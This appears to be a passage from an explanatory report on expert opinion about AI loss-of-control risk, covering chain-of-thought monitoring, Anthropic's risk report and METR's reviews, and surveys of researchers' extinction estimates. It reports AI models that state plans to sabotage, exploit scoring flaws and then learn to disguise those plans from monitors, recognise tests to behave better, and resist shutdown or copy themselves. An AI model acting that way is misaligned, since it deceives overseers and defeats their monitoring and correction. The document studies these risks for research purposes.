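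The 2026 edition of the *Singapore Consensus* has more evidence on some premises. When the *Science* paper came out, companies were mostly still trying to build AI agents that pursue goals with little supervision. The new edition describes such agents as widely deployed, and mentions some that earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. It also cites experiments on whether models can copy themselves or resist being shut down, but cautions that these are early evidence about component capabilities and do not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control. It calls assessing that risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

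The 2026 section on loss of control does not repeat the 2025 statement that experts lacked consensus on its likelihood. This is weak evidence that opinions have converged, because the organisers did not report a new count of views and may just have rewritten the section. The new section also covers more routes to loss of control: AI systems might undermine human control, people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems, or institutions might gradually hand over their influence to AI. The participants' agreement that loss of control deserves study therefore does not show which of these routes they expect.

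### A narrow claim about written reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers should have automated monitors read this text for signs of intended misbehaviour. The 41 authors included staff of the competing laboratories OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

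Their argument starts from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. A transformer processes text in layers, and information flows from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model writes it down and reads it back. The model can do a short calculation internally, but a long enough series of steps, each depending on the last, has to pass through the written text, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. Since models learn from human language, people can usually understand what the models write.

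Models may also write down reasoning that they could have done internally. Korbak and colleagues considered this habit less dependable than the need to write, because a model might stop if it learned that someone was reading. They reported that models caught misbehaving had often stated their plans openly, with phrases such as "Let's sabotage".

Both kinds of evidence could disappear. Developers might adopt new designs that do more of their reasoning without writing it down, or reward models only for correct answers until their written reasoning drifts away from readable English. Training a model to write acceptable reasoning could also backfire. Song and colleagues describe a system that wrote "let's hack" while it exploited flaws in the scoring of its programming work. When its developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to disguise them.

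The claim bears mainly on premise 5, since a monitor could give people a chance to intervene. Korbak and colleagues thought many of the most serious harms, such as a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's computers, were likely to require difficult reasoning, but they left the question open. They recommended monitoring only as an addition to other safety research, because harmful reasoning could take place where no monitor can read it.

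None of this required the authors to agree on how likely a model is to want to sabotage anything. Both someone who considers this very unlikely and someone who expects it can support a low-effort precaution, the latter as one of many. Even the narrow claim may not hold for long. By October 2026 recent models had become better at solving problems without written reasoning, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that this was already casting doubt on the method's future. The paper also presents evidence that developers may be able to preserve readable reasoning by training for it directly.

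### Compromise wording and overlapping authors

A joint text can show that its authors were willing to publish it together, but how strong it is as evidence of each person's views depends on how it was produced. Everyone named as an author on a scientific paper normally approves all of it, so the *Science* paper is good evidence that 25 people accepted its claims, at least in their hedged form. The Singapore organisers described rounds of comments but no vote, so a participant could have objected to a sentence that stayed in. The disclaimer in the *International AI Safety Report* makes it even weaker evidence of any individual's views, though it may be a better guide to the research because so many people reviewed it.

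Joint drafting can hide agreement as well as disagreement. A group that wants every member's approval tends to weaken a sentence until the most doubtful member accepts it. If 38 of the monitoring paper's 41 authors had been sure that the worst harms require difficult reasoning, and three had been unsure, the paper might still have called this an open question. Joint papers rarely report how many authors held each view, so readers cannot tell near-consensus from an even split.

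People who consider loss of control a fantasy have little reason to spend months writing about how to prevent it, and organisers tend to invite researchers who already work on the subject. Many contributors also worked on more than one of the projects. Bengio co-wrote the *Science* paper and the monitoring paper, chaired the International AI Safety Report and helped to lead both Singapore meetings. Russell took part in all of these except the monitoring paper, which Hinton endorsed. The Singapore organisers also took much of their first draft from the International AI Safety Report. The four projects therefore provide much less than four independent confirmations.

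### METR and Anthropic: one conclusion on different grounds

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, contains an eight-part argument about whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk "low". It had rated it "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic relied mainly on evidence about its models' capabilities, their alignment and its own safeguards. It judged that the models were unlikely to be good at causing serious harm covertly. It also thought a model was very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had discovered, citing its experience with earlier models, its training methods and its tests of the models' behaviour. It argued that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if a model were misaligned, though it was less confident of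 this if the misalignment was both pervasive and unknown.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less weight on safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

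The two sides had fairly similar general outlooks. Barnes had co-written the paper on monitoring with several Anthropic researchers the year before. Both sides also accepted the point about capability, but they disagreed about how much the other two kinds of evidence added.

In an invented example, a catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing one, is severely misaligned and gets past the safeguards. One assessor gives each condition a 10% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, so the overall risk is 0.1%. A second assessor gives the first condition a 0.4% chance and the other two 50% each, which also comes to 0.1%. If a new model is certainly capable of causing a catastrophe, the first assessor's estimate rises to 1% and the second's to 25%, although neither has changed their mind about alignment or safeguards.

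Several of Anthropic's reasons could also fail together if models recognise tests and behave better during them. The results for new models would then be less informative, and earlier models may have been less safe than they looked. Anthropic listed unnoticed test awareness among the limitations of its argument, along with sudden changes in capability as models grow. According to the 2026 *Singapore Consensus*, the outside evaluation company Apollo Research had already found that Claude 4.6 mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo's evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

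Jurkovic and colleagues described METR's review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the company's evidence without running new tests on its models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during the publication review.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI systems take over AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR's staff again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If AI is starting to speed up its own development, the limits on capability that reassured METR in October may not last long.

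## Large surveys: how much risk researchers report

A large survey can show how many people hold each view, which a joint paper cannot. The best known is the AI Impacts survey, which Katja Grace ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results had not appeared by June 2026, when AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still described them as "coming soon", so the newest figures date from October 2023. Grace and colleagues published their paper on those figures in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a paper from November 2026, still uses the 2023 answers to represent human researchers and compares them with the answers of 241 language models.

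### The AI Impacts figures

In 2023, 2,778 people responded to the AI Impacts survey, 15% of the 18,459 for whom AI Impacts had working email addresses. They had published at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The survey took about 16 minutes, and AI Impacts paid respondents $50 or an equivalent reward. In the invitation, AI Impacts described the subject only as the future of AI progress.

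Grace and colleagues asked every respondent about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, defined as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to assume that such machines would exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. About 58% of respondents gave it at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%.

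Among respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Asking researchers whether they are optimistic therefore reveals little about how much risk they see. When the Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors in 2023 where "we will land with AI in the end", 72% were optimistic and 17% pessimistic, but many of the optimists could have put the risk of extinction at 5% or higher.

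The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. The higher answers have been less stable. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Over the same period respondents came to expect much faster progress, and moved the date by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence from 2060 to 2047. These two changes are compatible because the risk question assumes that the machines exist, so an earlier date should raise the answer only for someone who thinks the world will be less prepared. A separate survey in 2019 asked 524 machine-learning authors about the same five outcomes, and their median for the worst was 2%.

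In 2023, 70% of the survey's respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it had, up from 49% in 2016. The survey defined this research as any work aimed mainly at reducing the potential risks of AI, so someone who worried only about unreliable medical software could agree. When asked about the pace of progress over the next five years, 35% said a slower pace would make them most optimistic, and 39% said a faster one would. 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

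### Three wordings of one question

Grace and colleagues also asked about extinction directly. They wrote three versions of the question and assigned each respondent one of them at random.

| Wording | People who answered | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General: future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control: human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
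| 100-year: as in the general wording, but within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The loss-of-control wording produced slightly higher figures than the general wording, when it should have produced lower or equal ones. Extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction from AI, so anyone who gives it a 10% chance should give at least 10% under the general wording, and more if they also fear, say, terrorists with engineered viruses.

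The gap may be partly chance. Different people answered each wording, and with groups this size, a difference of four percentage points would occur about one time in eleven even if the two groups held identical views. The doubled median also makes the gap look larger than it is, because most people answer in round numbers and the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the group gives 10% or more. However, the 2022 round had the same two medians, 5% and 10%, though only 149 and 162 people answered.

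Even if the true figures are equal, that needs explaining. Researcher B, the hypothetical researcher who based an estimate of 5% on misuse alone, would answer 5% to the general wording and close to zero to the one about loss of control. If many respondents had reasoned like B, the loss-of-control figures would have been clearly lower. Perhaps nearly everyone who expects extinction from AI expects it to come through loss of control. But respondents took misuse seriously too, as 73% thought that AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern. They may, however, have pictured a virus that kills millions without causing extinction.

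A simpler possible explanation is that most respondents picked a number that seemed to fit their general sense of how dangerous AI is, without adding up separate routes to extinction. The mention of losing control may have made the danger easier to imagine. This kind of error, in which people judge a specific story more likely than a broader event that includes it, is called the conjunction fallacy.

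The 100-year limit lowered the share giving at least 10% from 47% to 41%, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in ninety, so the answers were not arbitrary. But people can give a lower estimate when there is a time limit without having any account of how AI would kill or disempower them. The forecasts of timing were much less consistent. Respondents expected a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, even though an occupation consists of tasks. This suggests that the extinction figures reflect how worried respondents were, and that few respondents derived them from an argument like the one in six premises.

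### Does the survey presuppose the danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined a 2023 invitation to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's early 2024 article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

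He is right about the question with five outcomes. Suppose a researcher sees a 20% chance that high-level machine intelligence will ever exist, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does. That researcher believes the risk from such machines is 1%, but the survey would record 5%. The objection is weaker against the three extinction wordings, because they refer only to future AI and do not depend on high-level machine intelligence existing, yet the answers were at least as high. However, those wordings mention extinction to people who might never have raised it themselves.

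Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". The odd results for the three wordings support him.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained to Scientific American that it invited speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen, and that this drew attention away from more urgent problems. His complaint about the missing mechanism is fair, because people with different dangers in mind could give the same answer to the general wording.

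Grace's defence of her survey is more modest than the headlines about it. She told Scientific American that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she added that people had often assumed nobody working in AI was worried, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax. Even rough guesses are enough to refute that assumption, though she does not regard them as reliable forecasts.

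Another worry is that people with little practice using probabilities answer 5% when they mean something far smaller. The Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. Some of them first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who answered in the usual way.

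Grace thought this was unlikely to explain her results. Someone with a tiny probability in mind would more naturally enter 0 or 1 than 5, and it is hard to believe that the many respondents who entered 10% or 50% also meant a tiny number. As far as she knew, only that one study had found the effect. She also pointed out that people who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave somewhat higher numbers, with a median of 9% on the extinction questions, against 5% for people who had thought little about the subject. If the high figures came only from inexperience with rare events, more thought should have lowered them. But people may also think about a danger because it already worries them, so this comparison is not conclusive.

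### Who answers and who does not

A response rate of 15% leaves a lot of room for error, although AI Impacts considers it normal for a survey of this size, and Field's smaller survey of AI experts had a rate of only 10%. If fewer than about 49% of the people who did not reply would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, then most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted were below that level. That 49% is only nine percentage points lower than the share among those who did reply. Even if the respondents were unrepresentative, around 1,560 published researchers gave at least 5%.

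Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her for more work. She suspected that surveys like this attract junior people who get less email, and people who are "keen to have their voices heard". She also objected that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics.

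A shortage of senior researchers would not have distorted the results much. Among respondents with more than 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same as in the whole sample. The figure was 48% among those who had spent 20 years or more in their current field, so more replies from this second group might have lowered the overall figure slightly. Researchers who studied in Asia were less likely than average to reply, but those who did were more worried, with a median of 10% on the extinction questions. Grace argues that this made the overall figures too low.

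People with strong opinions could still have selected themselves. Grace replies that most recipients did not know what the survey was about. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, which means few people quit in protest when they came to extinction. She calculated that if the least concerned 5% had dropped out and another 5% had skipped the extinction question, the median would still be 5%. This covers only people who started the survey, not those who, like Dietterich, read the questions first and refused. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link where they could say why. Only 12 did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down.

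Her best evidence is a comparison within the sample. Some respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines only "a little" or "very little", which the survey illustrated with "It has come up in conversation a few times" and "I can't remember thinking about this". AI risk gave them no obvious reason to take part, yet their median for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports much higher estimates from a self-selected audience. Before a Harvard University event on the subject, attendees gave a median answer in the 40–60% range to a question adapted from the general wording.

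This reply is convincing on bias, but it supports the suspicion that respondents were not reasoning from premises. A person who can't remember thinking about smarter-than-human machines has not worked through planning, misalignment and power-seeking. Yet such people and their slightly better-informed colleagues together had the same median answer as the whole group.

Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that counts AI among the main threats to humanity. Grace replied in the AI Impacts FAQ that funding for this kind of work had been easy to find, so there was little reason to please anyone. The reply added that much of the funding was used to pay respondents, to reduce bias.

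### The 3% figure from University College London

A team at University College London (UCL) ran a larger survey in the summer of 2024, and its conclusion seems to contradict that of AI Impacts. The team first reported its findings in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the researchers' worries and states that only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risks.

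This figure comes from an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

The 3% is a share of people, whereas the 5% from AI Impacts is a probability, so one researcher could consistently contribute to both results. Someone who is almost certain that AI will fill the internet with misinformation, and who sees a 5% chance that it will end humanity, might name misinformation as the greater worry, especially if it is already spreading and extinction seems decades away. The UCL figure shows that existential risk is rarely the first concern that comes to mind, but not how many researchers think the risk is negligible, because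 the survey did not include that question.

Karanam, who did most of the sorting, answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". She later qualified this, writing that the 3% for existential risk "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about alignment or control, which accounted for 4.0% of answers. Another 2.0% were about superintelligent or sentient systems, 1.6% expressed unspecified fears about safety, and 1.0% were about disempowerment. One respondent in the last group feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI becomes more capable, which AI Impacts would have counted if it was permanent and severe. Together with existential risk, these categories add up to 12% of answers, but the real share is probably lower because the same answer could appear in more than one category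 and some respondents may not have had a catastrophe in mind.

Some answers in the misuse categories could also have been about catastrophes. Karanam noticed that few respondents explained what kind of misuse they meant, so someone who feared an engineered pandemic and someone who feared fake reviews may both have written something like "bad actors".

One result does bear on premise 1, which concerns very capable AI. About half the sample (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Among those who considered it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Belief in very capable AI therefore goes together with worry about losing control of it, as one would expect from the argument. However, the team deliberately left AGI undefined, and most people who thought it was inevitable still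 named a different main worry.

O'Donovan and colleagues have a deeper objection to the AI Impacts survey, which they think treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They also think that asking for a probability hides researchers' uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Their own respondents were mostly positive about AI, and only 9% thought its risks outweighed its benefits. Open questions are better for finding out what people care about but poor for measuring belief in a particular danger, so the two surveys complement each other more than either team tends to admit.

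Grace in turn criticised the UCL survey's methods. The team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv, and did not pay them. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Grace uses a rate of about 4%, which counts only the 4,260 responses the team analysed. The team acknowledges that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. Their sample is also broader than AI Impacts's, because it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

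### Other thresholds and other experts

In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at conferences on computational linguistics, the study of language using computers. According to Grace and colleagues, 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part. They had to agree or disagree that it is "plausible" that decisions by AI or machine-learning systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed.

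A researcher could agree with that statement while thinking the catastrophe is plausible but unlikely. However, the statement covers only catastrophes that result from decisions made by AI systems, so a researcher who fears only what malicious people might do with AI could reasonably disagree.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. It asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts, 4.75% among specialists in existential risk in general, and 0.38% among the 88 superforecasters. The expert groups were small, and Grace and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts.

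*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 participants from 37 countries. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

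The panel's average estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm from misalignment was about 17% if governments and companies carried on as usual, and 9% if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The panel put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more under business as usual. Even false or misleading information came to 12.8%, though few people would expect it to kill a million people in five years. The threshold is broad enough that a worldwide failure of payment systems could meet it by causing more than $100 billion in losses, without anyone dying.

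Panelists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI governance and risk, so they were not typical machine-learning researchers. Some nominated themselves. Each rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues warn that such people may be more concerned than other experts, particularly about their own specialities.

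### Why the figures differ so much

| Source | Who answered | Threshold | Time span | Type of question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, five outcomes (2023) | 2,704 authors at six AI venues | Extremely bad, such as human extinction | Long run, assuming high-level machine intelligence | Divide 100% among outcomes | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| Grace and colleagues, general extinction wording (2023) | 1,321 of the same authors | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | Probability | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
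| O’Donovan and colleagues (2024) | 3,718 authors of AI papers | None | No limit | Open question about the main worry | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Michael and colleagues (2022) | 327 computational linguists | As bad as an all-out nuclear war | This century | Agree or disagree that it is plausible | 36% agreed |
| Forecasting Research Institute (2022) | AI experts | Human extinction | By 2100 | Probability | Median 3% |
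| Forecasting Research Institute (2022) | 88 superforecasters | Human extinction | By 2100 | Probability | Median 0.38% |
| Saeri and colleagues (2025) | Specialists in AI risk | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion or comparable harm | Five years | Spread 100 points over levels of harm | Mean of about 17% for misalignment, or 9% with mitigations |

Some of the spread comes from comparing different kinds of number. The 3.4% and the 36% are shares of people, while the other results are probabilities, some of them medians and others means. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that the AI Impacts respondents who saw the general extinction wording had a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. Comparing the Delphi panel's mean of 17% with the AI Impacts median of 5% therefore makes the two groups look further apart than they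 may be.

The threshold for a catastrophe probably explains a good part of the rest. Saeri and colleagues compared their results with forecasting tournaments in which a catastrophe had to kill 800 million people. Forecasts of the chance of this happening by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The Delphi panel's threshold was 1 million deaths, and a large enough financial loss also counted. But the tournaments also had different participants, so no one can say how much of the gap is due to the threshold.

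When AI Impacts tested the effect of the time span by setting a 100-year limit, the answers changed only modestly. Who was asked had a large effect. In one tournament, AI experts and superforecasters estimated the probability of the same event over the same period, and the experts' median was about eight times higher. The experts know more about AI, but the superforecasters have a better record at prediction, so it is hard to resolve their disagreement by deciding which group to trust.

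In 2022, 48% of the AI Impacts respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, while only 36% of the computational linguists surveyed that year called a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war plausible. This is difficult to explain, because one would expect more people to accept the milder event. Computational linguists may be more sceptical than other AI researchers, or the ones who chose to answer may have been. The form of the question could also matter. Someone asked for a number may write 10% to be on the safe side, but the same person may decide the idea sounds far-fetched when offered only "agree" or "disagree".

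*Future progress in artificial intelligence* was posted in 2025, but its survey answers are more than a decade old, so it does not belong in a comparison of current opinion.

The Delphi study also varied its assumption about how hard people will try to prevent the harm, which the other surveys left open. The panel's estimate for misalignment fell by nearly half when its members assumed practical safety measures. AI Impacts did not tell its respondents what to assume, so one might have written 5% because they expected companies and governments to respond in time, while another wrote 10% because they expected them to carry on as before. Those two could agree entirely about how AI systems will behave and disagree only about premise 5, whether people will detect and correct the problem.

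## Survey questions about particular premises

A researcher's estimate that AI poses a 5% risk of extinction does not show which premises that researcher accepts. A few surveys have asked about some of the premises themselves. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked random subsets of their respondents about misaligned goals, power-seeking and a sudden acceleration of AI research. Field asked a much smaller group about more of the argument.

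Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. They rated nine statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Field adapted the statements from objections AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews. In this survey, AGI meant AI that is better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists.

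| Statement, shortened | Part of the argument | Agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | For premise 1 | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | Against premise 1, at least for now | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | Against premise 2 | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
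| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | For premise 4 | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Against premise 5 | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | Against the conclusion | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | For the conclusion | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
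| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | Value of safety work | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that people should care about | None | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

The safety researchers' averages deserve little weight because they appear to come from only seven people. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and all nine of their averages match a whole number divided by 7, after rounding (1.86 is 13 divided by 7, for instance). Respondents could also choose a neutral answer, so the 37% who expect AI to remain a tool do not imply that 63% expect the opposite. None of the nine statements is about premise 3, on whether training gives AI the goals its developers intended.

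### Can current methods lead to very capable AI?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. Press coverage focused on a result about premise 1. According to TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, 76% thought adding more computing power and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI.

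Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented this as an opinion about large language models, but the question was about scaling up current AI approaches in general. The 76% may also come from far fewer than 475 people, because AAAI let respondents choose which of the report's topics to answer questions about. Only 55% chose reasoning, and only 31% chose robots and other embodied AI.

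Field's respondents were about as doubtful, since only 27% agreed that existing methods can produce AGI. But Premise 1 requires only that people will be able to build very capable AI by some method. Stuart Russell, who served on the AAAI panel and is one of the best-known advocates of the loss-of-control argument, told New Scientist that the vast investments in scaling "always seemed to me to be misplaced", as TechSpot reports. The 42% who considered AGI too far away to be worth worrying about came closer to rejecting the premise, although some of them may have expected AGI eventually.

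Forecasts of particular abilities are easier to check. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance of this later than 2047, the respondents' date for machines that can do every task. These dates are inconsistent, because a machine that can do every task can also solve such a problem. But only about 250 people forecast each task, so the two dates come from partly different groups.

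In November 2026, AI came very close to meeting this milestone, which the survey's respondents did not expect for another two decades. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the Millennium Prize problems. He had found it with the company's model, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. It fell slightly short of the milestone, which ruled out human help, because Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November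 2026).

In September, OpenAI published a solution to another Millennium Prize problem, on the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 of its AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, saying that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

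AI is less impressive at some other kinds of research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported that it had tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Carlsmith's version of premise 1 required AI that outperforms the best humans at work that brings power, and mathematics is only a small part of such work.

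The proofs do not refute the 76%, because a respondent could maintain that today's systems are not AGI, or that they already go beyond the approaches of early 2025. Among people who answered AAAI's questions about reasoning, 62% thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of an AI system's techniques to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit logic and rules. Lean is a symbolic system, so those respondents were partly right about what a trustworthy proof would need, but a language model helped find the argument.

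Premise 1 is nonetheless much better supported than it was when these researchers answered, and it is now harder to dismiss AGI as too distant to worry about. This changes people's estimates of the overall risk by different amounts, a good deal for the hypothetical researcher A and hardly at all for C.

These results slightly support premise 2, because a search that lasts for days involves some planning. They don't support premise 3. Lean accepts only valid proofs, so a system that satisfies the checker has done almost exactly what its users wanted. There is no such checker for running a company or advising a patient. A proof also isn't evidence that a system would seek power or that people would fail to stop it. All three surveys predate these results, so they can't show how many respondents have since changed their minds.

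### Goals of their own, and the wrong goals

On premise 2, respondents were on average almost exactly neutral (3.06) about Field's statement that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own. One respondent thought that intelligence and autonomy were independent, and that current language models had "no intrinsic motivations or objectives". But someone can agree with the statement and still accept the premise. A system that spends a week carrying out a plan to win an election for its user is planning towards a goal, even though the goal is the user's.

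The best evidence on premise 3 is a set of questions that AI Impacts asked about an argument Russell published in 2014. Russell argued that the main concern is machines that are very good at making decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness." Such a machine chooses the actions that score best on a utility function, a formula that assigns a value to each outcome. Russell warned that the formula may not match human values, which are hard to define, and that any sufficiently capable system will act to preserve itself and acquire resources because both help it do its task.

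Russell also explained why a small omission from the formula could matter a great deal. If the formula includes only some of the variables that affect the outcome, the system will often push the others to extreme values. For example, if a city's traffic-light system is designed only to reduce drivers' average delay, it will keep pedestrians waiting indefinitely to save each driver a second, because pedestrians' time is not in the formula. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

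AI Impacts asked 1,322 people whether this argument points to an important problem. In response, 54% called the problem at least very important, including 13% who placed it among the most important in the field. Another 32% considered it moderately important, and 5% thought it was not a real problem. Asked separately about difficulty, 57% said it was harder than other problems in AI and 13% said it was easier. Grace and colleagues report that respondents rated the problem as more important, more urgent and more difficult than respondents in 2016 had.

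This is better evidence of agreement on a technical point than any estimate of the probability of extinction, but it has two weaknesses. First, people can think that an argument points at an important problem without expecting a catastrophe. Second, the question combined premise 3 with part of premise 4, so someone who accepted that formulas leave things out but doubted that machines would try to preserve themselves had to give one answer to both.

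Respondents were evenly divided on the value of working on the problem now, with 31% rating it more valuable than work on other problems in AI, 30% less valuable, and 39% equally valuable. AI Impacts did not ask for their reasons. Those who did not rate it more valuable may have expected the problem to become serious only when AI was much more capable, or thought that nobody yet knew how to make progress on it. Anyone who was waiting because the problem seemed distant has less reason to wait after the results of 2026.

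AAAI's report sets out much the same argument in its chapter on ethics and safety, describing self-preservation and the acquisition of resources as "logical necessities for pursuing almost any objective". The published summary of the survey answers for that chapter mentions no question about whether respondents agreed with this argument. It reports that 75% named misinformation as a pressing ethical challenge and that 56% wanted better coordination between people who work on present harms and people who study long-term risks.

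### Will AI seek power?

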